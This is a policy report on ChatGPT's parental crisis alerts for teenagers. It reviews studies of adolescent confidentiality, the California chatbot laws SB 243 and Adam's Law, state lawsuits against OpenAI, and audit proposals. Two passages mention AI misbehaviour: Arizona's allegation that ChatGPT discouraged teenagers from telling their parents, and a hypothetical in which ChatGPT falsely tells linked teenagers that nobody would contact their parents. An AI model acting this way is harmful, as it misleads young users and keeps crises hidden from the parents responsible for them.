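The RAND survey mentioned earlier, reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), has the best figures on secrecy. It covered 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, most had told nobody, 28% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

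These percentages don't show how many respondents kept their feelings to themselves, because the question was whether they had told anyone about using the chatbot. A girl could tell her mother that she was depressed and never mention ChatGPT. Young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were also more likely than others to have asked a chatbot for advice, so some people who turn to chatbots also confide in others. The percentages are also based on fewer than 200 people, many of them adults.

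Interviews help explain why a teenager might prefer a chatbot. Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, spoke to 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had injured themselves in the past month. Several had avoided the subject with therapists, or chosen their words carefully, because a therapist might have to tell their parents. One said this rule had kept them from looking for help at all. Some talked to ChatGPT instead, and one found it "almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human."

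These interviews show that fear of a parent finding out keeps some teenagers from talking to a therapist. Still, 15 of the 21 teenagers had been in therapy at some point, and ten said they had told a therapist about injuring themselves. The interviews ended in April 2025, five months before OpenAI introduced alerts, so they can't show how teenagers reacted to the alerts.

In two other studies, researchers asked young people what they would want from AI tools for health. For *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025), they described imaginary products to adolescents, some of whom worried more about their parents seeing sensitive information than about the public seeing it. The young people in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026) wanted to decide who could see their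 messages, but they also wanted a chatbot to detect when someone was describing an imminent plan for self-harm or violence.

An alert that leaves out the teenager's messages could satisfy both wishes. However, some of these young people might have preferred the chatbot to offer them a crisis line when it noticed danger, rather than tell a parent.

### What parents want to know

Many teenagers have reason to expect their parents to disapprove of them confiding in a chatbot. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 58% of American parents said they were not OK with their teenager using a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 18% said they were. Many parents who receive an alert therefore learn two unwelcome things, that their child is in trouble and that the child told a chatbot about it.

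Parents may also fail to notice if a teenager stops confiding. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 from forums for parents, all about young people using AI for companionship. Emotional support appeared as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts but 5% of the parents'. Berkane and colleagues argue that parents notice late-night use because it leaves traces outside the chat, and sexual messages because they stand out in the log. But a conversation about a fight with a friend leaves no such traces and doesn't stand out in the log.

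The 5% amounts to about seven posts, and people who post on Reddit aren't a fair sample of families. Still, the argument also applies to alerts. If a girl stopped telling ChatGPT how she felt, her parents would see no change on their screen and might take the lack of alerts as a sign that she was fine.

Parents and professionals disagree about how much parents should be told. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters to eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. The experts would generally tell parents only about a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. One expert thought no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents. Many of the parents also wanted to be told about sex, drugs, bullying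 or disturbing characters. Both groups wanted alerts to include context and advice rather than raw transcripts.

OpenAI's alerts are closer to what the experts wanted. But Yu and colleagues didn't interview teenagers about alerts, so the experts' view of what teenagers would accept is an informed guess. They also recruited the experts, some of whom were parents, through an online panel.

Other researchers have proposed telling parents more. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) recommends letting parents see a short summary when their child gets a safety warning in ChatGPT. This would help a parent whose child had come close to danger without triggering an alert. But the child would also learn that their parents might find out about any awkward question they ask.

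Parents in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) wanted chatbots tailored to their own wishes and their children's needs. That is reasonable for a content filter, but if alerts were tailored too, two friends using the same app could have different rules, and neither could be sure what the app would send to a parent unless it showed them their own rules.

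### What doctors' promises do

The experiment that comes closest to the question is nearly 30 years old. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban high schools in California to three groups. Each group heard a different version of a recorded visit to a doctor, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention confidentiality. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire.

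When the doctor made either promise, 46.5% of teenagers were willing to talk about sensitive subjects such as sexuality, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor made no promise. The type of promise also affected whether they would come back.

| What the doctor said | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 93 of 175 (53%) |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 122 of 196 (62%) |
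| Completely confidential | 137 of 190 (72%) |

An honest description of ChatGPT's alerts would resemble the middle row: a parent won't see your messages, but we may tell them if you seem to be in danger. Hearing about the exceptions lowered students' willingness to return to the doctor by 10 percentage points, but it was still nine points higher than for a doctor who said nothing about confidentiality. That nine-point difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 19 points. Even so, the result gives OpenAI little reason to fear that explaining the alerts would drive away more teenagers than not mentioning them.

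The students were listening to a doctor they would never meet, and they only predicted what they would do. Most were presumably not in crisis. A suicidal teenager might care much more about the exceptions, because they would apply to him.

*Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* describes interviews with 20 Americans aged 12 to 18 who had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Nearly all either felt comfortable when a doctor asked about suicide or thought the question was important. But some answered less honestly because they feared how their parents would react. One said they toned down their answers to avoid making their parents sad. The interviewees wanted doctors to explain confidentiality first, and to help work out whether a parent or another adult was the right person to involve.

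That study probably understates the fear, because everyone under 18 needed a parent's permission to take part. A teenager hiding suicidal thoughts from their parents would have been unlikely to ask for it. Ramirez and colleagues got their ethics board to waive parental consent for this reason.

*A Matter of Trust*, a paper on confidentiality in the treatment of children and adolescents, reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make young patients more willing to raise sensitive topics. It also cites research in which most adolescents had never had such a conversation with their mental health provider. Both these providers and OpenAI seem to be failing to explain confidentiality to young people, though doing so would take little time.

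### The teenagers with most to hide

How the average teenager reacts to oversight may matter less than how the few an alert would concern react. In *Considerations of Privacy and Confidentiality in Developing a Clinical Support Tool*, researchers asked adolescents about a tool that screens for smoking. Most had never smoked, and many of those said they had nothing to hide and would answer the same way with a parent in the room. Several expected friends who smoked to hold back. *Adolescent perspectives about their participation in alcohol intervention research in emergency care* reports interviews with 27 adolescents who had joined alcohol trials in English emergency departments, so their situation was closer to that of the friends who smoked. The interviews suggested that a parent's presence could make adolescents less honest about drinking.

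Cheng and colleagues surveyed 1,295 American high school students for *Confidentiality in health care* (1993). Of these students, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, but only 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. Most teenagers who want privacy would therefore still seek help, at least from a doctor.

The clearest evidence about who would stay away comes from American sexual health clinics, because politicians have repeatedly proposed making them notify parents. *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (Reddy, Fleming and Swain, 2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin about what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents they were seeking prescription contraceptives. 59% said they would stop using all the clinic's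 sexual health services, stop using some of them, or delay testing or treatment for HIV and other infections. Almost all (99%) said they would continue having sex.

A larger survey was less discouraging. In *Adolescents' reports of parental knowledge of adolescents' use of sexual health services*, Jones, Purcell and colleagues (2005) surveyed 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states. About 60% said their parents already knew they used the clinic. According to MDedge, a medical news site, most said they would keep using the clinic even if it had to notify their parents, or would switch to over-the-counter contraceptives.

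In that survey, 79% of girls whose parents knew about their visits would still get prescription contraceptives from the clinic if it notified their parents, compared with only about 30% of girls whose parents didn't know. Notification would therefore mostly reach parents who already knew, while most of the other girls would stay away. An alert about suicide has the same problem, because it is most useful to a parent who suspects nothing, and that parent's child may have the strongest reason to avoid triggering it.

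Both surveys measured intentions, but a study of an actual change in the law found a similar pattern. In *The impact of parental consent on the HIV testing of minors*, Meehan, Hansen and Klein (1997) compared the year before Connecticut stopped requiring parental consent for minors' HIV tests with the year after. Visits by 13- to 17-year-olds to publicly funded testing sites rose 44%, from 656 to 945. Public awareness of HIV was also changing in those years, so the law may not explain the whole increase.

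### How parents find things out

Oversight could also backfire at home if teenagers who feel watched stop confiding in their parents. In *Parental Monitoring*, Stattin and Kerr (2000) studied 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, and found that parents knew what their children were doing mainly because the children chose to tell them. This changed how psychologists think about monitoring. Earlier studies had found that teenagers got into less trouble when their parents knew where they were and what they were doing, and researchers had taken this as proof that monitoring works.

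If monitoring makes teenagers tell their parents less, parents could end up knowing less than before. But a survey at one point in time can't show whether openness or good behaviour came first, because teenagers who behave well have less to hide and may talk more for that reason. Kerr, Stattin and Burk (2010) followed families over time and again found that what teenagers volunteered predicted what parents later knew, while the parents' own monitoring did not.

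Other research has found that parents' questions can help some teenagers. *Revisiting Parental Monitoring* (Laird, Marrero and Sentse, 2010) linked such questions to less antisocial behaviour among teenagers who spent a lot of time unsupervised and were less inclined to accept their parents' authority. These teenagers may be the least likely to volunteer anything, so parents who wait for them to talk may learn little.

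None of these studies covered a tool that alerts parents only in a crisis. Such an alert doesn't have to replace what teenagers choose to tell their parents about their day, and suicidal thoughts are among the things they are least likely to mention.

Children's opinions of monitoring software are much harsher. *Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) analysed 736 reviews of 37 parental control apps posted by children and teenagers. According to a summary by Yu and colleagues, 76% of the reviews gave the app one star, and the young reviewers reported damage to their relationships with their parents. People who are angry about an app are more likely to review it, though, so the percentage is weak evidence of how most supervised children feel. Many of the apps also blocked or tracked far more than ChatGPT's link does.

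Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2024) reviewed the wider research in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* Some studies found benefits, while others found harm or no effect. This variation is unsurprising, since "parental control" can mean anything from a pornography filter to an app that copies every text message. The review gives no reason to assume that ChatGPT's alerts are either harmful or harmless.

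### How a chatbot differs from a clinic or a phone filter

A doctor can soften the effect of an exception to confidentiality by explaining it, noticing when a teenager goes quiet, and discussing how to tell a parent. OpenAI's alerts come from a reviewer the teenager never meets, and the teenager has no chance to discuss them first. This suggests that alerts might deter teenagers more than a doctor's exceptions do.

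A chatbot is also much easier to replace than a clinic. A girl who avoids a clinic may have nowhere else to get a prescription, so she has a reason to put up with the rules. If she dislikes ChatGPT's alerts, she can open another chatbot in seconds. She can also keep using ChatGPT for homework, so OpenAI might see no drop in her use.

Alerts can affect what a teenager writes only if he remembers them. A patient sees the doctor in front of him, and a child with a phone filter notices it whenever it blocks something, but a boy who accepted his mother's link a year ago may never have seen any sign of an alert, and ChatGPT does little to remind him. The deterrent effect may therefore be small today because few teenagers know how alerts work. It could grow quickly in a school where one student's parents received an alert.

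Some teenagers who left a monitored assistant for another chatbot would get worse help. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, describes a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* in which researchers simulated 75 conversations with adolescents in crisis across 25 chatbots. Companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners, gave less appropriate and less empathetic replies than general assistants and were worse at referring the user to help. A boy who left ChatGPT for a companion chatbot could get a worse reply, and his parents could miss the alert that ChatGPT would have sent.

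Nobody knows how many teenagers would respond to crisis alerts by moving to a service without them. Some might choose Gemini, a general assistant that has no such alerts. A few might talk to a friend or ring a crisis line instead, and could be better off. The teenagers most worried about a parent finding out may have refused to link their accounts, in which case the alerts give them no reason to leave.

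### How many would have to hold back

Alerts can discourage some teenagers from confiding in ChatGPT and still lead more parents to learn of a crisis. In this invented example, 100 linked teenagers are in crisis, and all of them would write to ChatGPT about it if there were no alerts. Of those who write, 20% tell a parent because ChatGPT encourages them to. Those who hold back or leave tell no one.

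| Type of alert | Teenagers who hold back or leave | Share of the remaining crises that trigger an alert | Parents who find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 20 |
| Narrow and fairly reliable | 10 | 50% | 54 |
| Broad and fairly reliable | 40 | 60% | 41 |
| Narrow and unreliable | 10 | 10% | 25 |
| Broad and unreliable | 40 | 10% | 17 |

With narrow alerts, 90 teenagers still write. Eighteen of them tell a parent themselves, and alerts reach the parents of half of the other 72, so the parents of 54 teenagers find out. Broad alerts catch a larger share of the crises that teenagers write about, but fewer parents find out because so many teenagers have stopped writing. The strongest argument against extending alerts to subjects such as sex or drugs is that some teenagers could stop making the suicide disclosures that OpenAI's alerts are meant to catch.

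Only the last row is worse than having no alerts. If alerts work half the time, about 67 of the 100 teenagers would have to hold back before fewer parents found out than with no alerts. If alerts work one time in ten, 29 would be enough. Nobody has measured how often ChatGPT's alerts work or how many teenagers hold back because of them, but the 10-point penalty in Ford and colleagues' experiment is well below both thresholds. Among the girls whose parents didn't know about their clinic visits, about 70% would no longer get their prescriptions there, which is above both thresholds. But they were responding to a rule that would tell parents about every such request, not only about emergencies.

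The example also counts every informed parent as a success, which is wrong for teenagers whose parents are dangerous. It assumes that a parent learning from an alert is as good as the teenager choosing to tell them. An alert that helps in one crisis could do harm later if it makes the teenager hide the next one.

### Alerts that teenagers agree to

Ramirez and colleagues' study is itself some evidence that teenagers will talk under a rule like this. Before the interview, each participant had to give the name and number of a trusted adult whom the researchers could contact if there were signs of suicide risk, and the interviewer explained the conditions at the start. The 21 teenagers still talked openly about injuring themselves, and one 18-year-old described having recently been suicidal. The researchers judged the immediate risk to be low, helped the participant make a safety plan, and didn't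 need to contact anyone.

Teenagers who disliked the condition could have stayed out of the study, so the study can't show how many would accept such a rule. The rule also differed from ChatGPT's alerts in two ways that probably made it easier to accept. The teenagers chose the adult, who didn't have to be a parent, and they heard the conditions just before they started talking.

Even people who worry about surveillance tend to accept an exception for suicide, as the experts in Yu and colleagues' study generally did. One compared it to a counselling session, where the counsellor would have to report it. There seems to be no large survey asking teenagers whether they would want a parent told, and about what. The claims that many teenagers want alerts and that alerts would stop them from talking both rest on small studies.

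A link that a parent and teenager agree on is very different from a parent secretly reading the teenager's chats. Secret reading shows the parent far more than an alert does, and it doesn't discourage the teenager from writing as long as he doesn't know about it. Problems start when the parent acts on something she could only have learned from his messages. Hawk and colleagues (2013), in *I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For*, followed Dutch adolescents and their parents over time. When adolescents felt that their parents were invading their privacy, this predicted more secrecy and parents who later knew less. The study can't prove that snooping caused the secrecy, but it gives parents a practical reason not to snoop, in addition to the ethical ones.

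A teenager knows about the link to a parent's ChatGPT account when she accepts it, but it can come to feel like secret monitoring. If ChatGPT told her that nobody would contact her parents, she would feel betrayed by an alert, and she might blame her mother, who did nothing wrong. Being vague with teenagers about alerts might lead them to disclose more for a while, but after each alert a teenager, and probably her friends, would learn not to believe what ChatGPT says about privacy.

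OpenAI could measure how much an honest explanation of alerts discourages teenagers from confiding in ChatGPT, without switching off anyone's alerts. It could send a clear reminder of how alerts work to a randomly chosen half of its linked teenagers, and to the other half three months later. During those three months, it could compare how often the two groups mentioned self-harm, unlinked their accounts or stopped using ChatGPT, and publish only the totals. A drop in mentions of self-harm wouldn't show whether teenagers had talked to someone else instead, so OpenAI would also need to ask them in an anonymous survey.

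## What laws and courts require of parental controls

OpenAI launched its parental controls two weeks before California enacted its first law on companion chatbots, which didn't require such controls. A newer California law will require several parental tools starting 1 July 2027. At least ten states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety for young people, and some of them allege that it misled parents.

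### California's first law and the bill Newsom vetoed

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the first law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that offer companion chatbots in California. It defines these as AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what the company built it for, which would weaken any argument OpenAI could make that ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a companion.

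*SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, also sets out the duties in SB 243. Companies must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who raise these subjects to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

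SB 243 gives parents very little beyond a general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" and blamed industry pressure, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

His organisation had sponsored a stronger bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions with them. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, which the California Legislature's *AB 1064* reprints, he called such interactions "abhorrent" but wrote that the state couldn't prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". He promised to work on another bill the next year.

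### The ballot measure and the Institute's findings

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure to regulate chatbots in California. A coalition of child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations criticised the measure and how it was proposed, and wanted the legislature to regulate chatbots instead. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1119 and a parallel bill then built on the measure's framework.

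Common Sense Media was therefore OpenAI's political partner months before its Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk. Readers could suspect the Institute of going easy on a former ally, although its rating gives little sign of that, or of being too harsh, because a group that campaigns for regulation has a reason to report that voluntary protections fail. The Los Angeles Times reported that Common Sense Media sponsored SB 1119, while the committee's July analysis lists the bill's author as its sponsor. The organisation has a stake in the policy in either case.

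These ties matter more for the Institute's rating and recommendations, which depend on judgement, than for factual results such as whether an alert arrived on a particular account. Another team could check those results by repeating the test.

### What Adam's Law will require

Common Sense Media's assessment mentions a "new California law" that will require companies to turn off certain data settings for teenagers, even for those who unlink their accounts. It doesn't name the law, but the description fits SB 1119, officially called Adam's Law. The bill became law on 10 September 2026, when Newsom approved it (CalMatters, *SB 1119*, 2026), and its main duties start on 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

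If the law covers ChatGPT, OpenAI will have to change much of what linked and unlinked teenagers in California get.

| Feature | ChatGPT in late 2026 | Adam's Law from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | On in most places unless a parent switches it off | Off unless a linked parent switches it on, with some leeway for ages 16 and 17 |
| Push notifications to the teenager | Not among the parent's settings | Off unless a linked parent switches them on |
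| One continuous session | No limit, only break reminders | One hour unless a linked parent changes it |
| Total time per day | No limit unless a parent sets quiet hours | Two hours unless a linked parent changes it |
| The whole assistant | No off switch for parents | Parents can disable it for under-16s |
| Suicide or self-harm crisis | OpenAI may alert a linked parent | The company must alert a linked parent or connect the teenager to a helpline |

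Adam's Law reverses OpenAI's defaults by keeping the strict settings locked until a parent links an account and loosens them. A teenager can therefore no longer get looser settings by unlinking.

This also gives teenagers a reason to accept a link. A boy who wants ChatGPT to remember his French vocabulary would need his mother to turn memory on from her account. The time limits would matter to fewer people, since OpenAI says the average teenager spends less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to a press release distributed by ACCESS Newswire (2026). However, a locked setting also gives teenagers a reason to pose as adults.

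Adam's Law is meant to prevent this by requiring companies to use an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, with another method as a fallback. If the boy told ChatGPT that he was 19 but his mother had set up his phone with his real age, the signal should show that he was younger. A company can instead give every user the child protections and unlock the parental settings only when it actually knows that someone is an adult.

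### Alerts under the new law

The alert duty applies only when a company "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The company must notify a linked parent as soon as practicable, give the child streamlined access to a crisis helpline, or both. A company could comply by offering only a helpline button, so the law doesn't guarantee an alert even to parents with linked accounts. It also doesn't require alerts about eating disorders or violence, though OpenAI already sends them.

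Legislators weakened the parental notification requirement over the summer. The June draft would have required companies to notify linked parents within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of harm. It covered more dangers than the final law and didn't let companies choose a helpline instead. Twelve hours is far too slow for a suicidal teenager, but a fixed limit would have made a three-day delay clearly illegal.

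The final text would protect teenagers like Amara, the Institute's invented 14-year-old with an abusive father, better than OpenAI's published rules do. A company must use the helpline instead of alerting a parent if the alert would risk serious harm to the child. If it does alert a parent, it must tell the child that it is doing so. It must also explain to linked teenagers, in clear language suited to their age, that a parent may hear about signs of danger. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that its explanation was clear if ChatGPT kept telling linked teenagers that nobody would contact their parents.

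Another section applies after an alert has gone out, or when a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on the child's conversations with the chatbot. The company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and, if practicable, notify a parent unless it has already done so. This section doesn't repeat the exception for dangerous homes.

The preserved records could help a family learn what happened before a death, but a living teenager might object to them. The same section leaves parents free to request a child's personal information under California's general privacy law. Depending on how courts and companies apply that law, a parent might use it to obtain a transcript that OpenAI refuses to share through linked accounts.

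### Advertising and data

Adam's Law restricts companies' advertising and data use directly instead of giving parents a setting to control them. Companies can't sell a child's personal information, use what a child writes in a chat to target ads, or show ads based on the child's activity on other sites. They can still show clearly labelled ads based on age, approximate location, device, or an interest in a product that came up in the same session.

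Common Sense Media's summary is therefore a little too broad. The law will ban only the most intrusive kinds of advertising to teenagers. It also lets a company leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if effective safeguards stop the memory from undermining their safety.

The law is less clear about training. It limits the use of a child's personal information to what is necessary to provide or maintain the service the child requested, protect safety, or meet legal obligations. That seems to rule out training future models on a teenager's identifiable chats by default. But OpenAI could argue that training maintains the service, or that chats stripped of identifying details are no longer personal information.

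### Enforcement and a possible gap

California's attorney general and some other public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation, or $15,000 if the violation is intentional. A violation affecting 10,000 teenagers could therefore cost up to $50 million if negligent and $150 million if intentional. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over breaches of the main protections, including the rules on crises and default settings.

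The law may briefly leave minors with less protection. It deletes the duties in SB 243 that apply only to known minors, including the three-hour reminders and the measures against sexual material. According to GovBuddy, most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, and this one sets no later date for the deletion. Read literally, the old duties would end in January 2027 and their replacements would start in July. OpenAI already refuses sexual roleplay with teenagers, so the gap would matter more for companies that do only what the law requires.

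### When a parent's consent is a legal requirement

US federal law requires parental consent only for children under 13. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, in force since 2000, a company must get verifiable parental consent before collecting a child's personal information if its service is aimed at children under 13 or it knows the user is that young. The company can verify consent by, for example, getting a signed form, taking a card payment or checking the parent's government ID. An accepted ChatGPT invitation wouldn't normally meet this standard, because it doesn't establish that the adult is a parent.

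OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use it anyway. The state wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from these children without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

OpenAI's terms require 13- to 17-year-olds to have a parent's permission, but the federal act doesn't. A state can still sue if a company tells the public that teenagers need permission and then doesn't check. A court could find the statement misleading even though no law required the company to make it.

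Under European data protection law, a company that relies on consent to process a child's data must get that consent from a parent if the child is under 16. Countries can lower this age limit, but not below 13. The company must make reasonable efforts to check that the consent comes from a parent. It can avoid these requirements by relying on another legal ground, such as a contract.

Under the UK data protection regulator's Children's Code, services that children are likely to use should explain any parental controls to the child and show an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring the child. The code has applied in full since September 2021. A yearly reminder about alerts would fit the code's purpose well, although an alert sent only in a crisis is a much weaker form of monitoring than a live activity feed.

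### Federal action and the order against Meta

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into the risks that several AI companies' chatbots pose to children. Among other things, it asked what the companies tell parents about those risks. The inquiry gathers information and doesn't itself require companies to offer alerts or controls.

Congress has debated the subject but hasn't settled it. In October 2026, Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach said that members had introduced more than 150 bills and that the vast majority hadn't had a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). He called waiting for a federal solution "foolish." Kobach was announcing a lawsuit at the time, so he had a reason to stress the delay.

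Courts can act sooner. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve AI chatbots. TechRepublic's report on the order doesn't mention parental controls among the changes. The order applies only to Meta, but several states suing OpenAI are seeking similar orders.

### What the states allege about parents

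Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The opening paragraph of its complaint reads "Not so," with a footnote citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls. The state also objects to an OpenAI ad on LinkedIn. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes the ad as promising parents that "always-on teen safety protections and additional parental controls are built into ChatGPT."

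Florida alleges that minors have become addicted to a tool that collects their data "with no parental oversight". Taken literally, the claim about oversight is wrong, because parents had been able to link accounts for eight months. The suit's narrower allegations are stronger. According to KRDO, Florida argues that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification and that OpenAI doesn't require children to link to a parent. According to KION, the state also alleges that even linked parents hear about concerning content only in "limited situations". OpenAI doesn't dispute that linking is optional, but it replied that it had built protections for minors into its products, including age prediction, stricter defaults for users whose age is uncertain, and tools for parents.

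On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that the company broke consumer protection laws and created a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT treats young users. No court has ruled on the allegations.

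West Virginia accuses OpenAI of deceiving parents (Dickerson, 2026, *McCuskey, other AGs sue OpenAI for deceiving about safety*). Idaho alleges that the company misled the public into believing ChatGPT was a "safe, teen-appropriate tool", and Iowa repeats Florida's phrase about parental oversight (both quoted in Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*).

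In the Institute's tests, most of ChatGPT's replies to crisis prompts encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult, which doesn't fit Arizona's allegation well. But Outlook India, citing the Associated Press, notes that the allegations may concern events before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that adding safeguards doesn't prove the product is now safe.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving safeguards "such as parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protection", according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). He gave nearly the same answer when Oregon sued on 17 November.

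Oregon's case deals most directly with the parental tools. According to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT for Teens didn't alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The state wants at least $2.035 billion in damages. As KLCC summarises it, the claim about alerts goes further than the published evidence, because the Institute did receive two alerts after the August launch. If Oregon relies on the Institute's new accounts, OpenAI will presumably raise the three-hour wait again.

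That wait could also hurt OpenAI in court. Consumer protection cases often depend on what a company told its customers and when. Parents who linked accounts before OpenAI added the wait to its help page had no notice of it, and the alerts for disordered eating started weeks after OpenAI announced them. A state could prove both facts from dated documents, which would be much easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular teenager's illness. It isn't clear from reports of the complaints whether any state relies on these facts.

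### Who is responsible when a parent doesn't link

OpenAI cites parental controls as a safeguard whenever a state sues it. The legal question is how much these controls should count towards its duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

Kirra Pendergast's company Safe on Social, which sells safety services to schools, argues in its ACCESS Newswire release that alerts "quietly hand the job to families". Alerts work only if a parent has the time and confidence to link accounts and the teenager is willing. The company has a commercial interest in finding fault, but few families use similar tools on social media, which supports its argument.

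It also argues that if the alerts weren't yet working for the testers, they weren't working for families either. That is true of the first three hours, but a family links accounts once and may use them for years.

There are good reasons to give companies some credit for parental controls. A mother knows better than OpenAI whether her son is ready for voice mode. If courts gave no weight to the controls, companies would have less reason to build them. They might even drop alerts to avoid being sued by grieving families over an alert they failed to send.

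The credit should depend on how many teenagers the controls protect. In the earlier invented example, the parents of 35 out of 1,000 teenagers in crisis got an alert. A company shouldn't be able to use those alerts to defend itself over what happened to the other 965. It also shouldn't be able to blame the parents of those 965, since some didn't know the controls existed and others had a teenager who declined the link.

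Adam's Law requires companies to assess risks, limit harmful content and handle crises whether or not a parent has linked an account, and parents can't waive those duties. Parents can loosen only the memory, notification and time settings. If a father removes the two-hour limit and his daughter then spends all night on ChatGPT, the company could reasonably cite his choice in its defense. It couldn't reasonably do so if the chatbot encouraged her to starve herself.

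### Whether companies should publish alert results

Adam's Law doesn't set a minimum share of crises that a company must detect, even though a company can't meet its duty to act on a crisis it misses. The duty to send an alert begins when the company "determines" that a threat exists, so a company with a poor detector would have fewer alerts to send. The company's general duty to reduce the risks it identifies might cover this weakness, but probably only an audit or a lawsuit would expose it.

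The law requires independent audits. Companies must complete the first audit by 1 January 2029, or before release if the chatbot launches later, and repeat it every two years. The auditor's report must describe how the company tested whether its protections work. The attorney general gets a summary and can request the full report for cause, but the public sees only a high-level summary. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, so many smaller companion apps may go unaudited for years.

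By the first deadline, OpenAI will have been sending alerts for more than three years. The June draft would have required yearly audits and given researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the final law does neither. From July 2027, SB 243 will also require companies to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often their chatbots refer users to crisis services. These reports will not cover the number of alerts sent to parents.

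Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to publish what triggers alerts and how long they should take. It also wants companies to give independent researchers test access and data. The Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated account in November 2025 and found that some parental controls took effect late, according to TechRepublic.

An auditor could do better with OpenAI's cooperation. It could link 100 test accounts, wait a day, and run one scripted crisis conversation on each without telling the reviewers which accounts were tests. If 50 alerts arrived, the true sensitivity for conversations like those would probably be between 40% and 60%. The auditor could also read a sample of real flagged conversations under strict confidentiality and check how often the reviewers made a sound decision.

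OpenAI has a good reason to keep its detection rules confidential, because publishing the exact triggers could help teenagers avoid them. That reason doesn't apply to results, so OpenAI could publish the share of active teenage accounts with a linked parent, the number of alerts, the typical delay, and the sensitivity that an auditor measured. The number of alerts alone would reveal little, because 500 in a month could mean that the system caught nearly every crisis on linked accounts or missed most of them.

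Adam's Law requires companies to promote parental controls and, from 2028, to test with parents and children whether people can find and use them. It doesn't require companies to publish how many families use the controls. OpenAI could very easily release that figure, and courts and legislators could use it to judge the controls' reach.
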